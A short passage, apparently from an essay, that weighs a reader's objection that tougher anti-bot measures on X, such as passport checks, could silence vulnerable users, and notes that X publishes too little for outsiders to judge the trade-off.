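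Another reader replied that trying can be worse than doing nothing, because an effort to catch more can do more harm than it prevents. This objection is stronger, and it applies to several of the measures above. If X required a passport from everyone, it would probably have fewer bots, but it would also lose some of the people with most reason to fear being identified. A platform that reports fewer bots or missed threats has improved only if it didn't silence more users to achieve this, and X has published too little for outsiders to tell.
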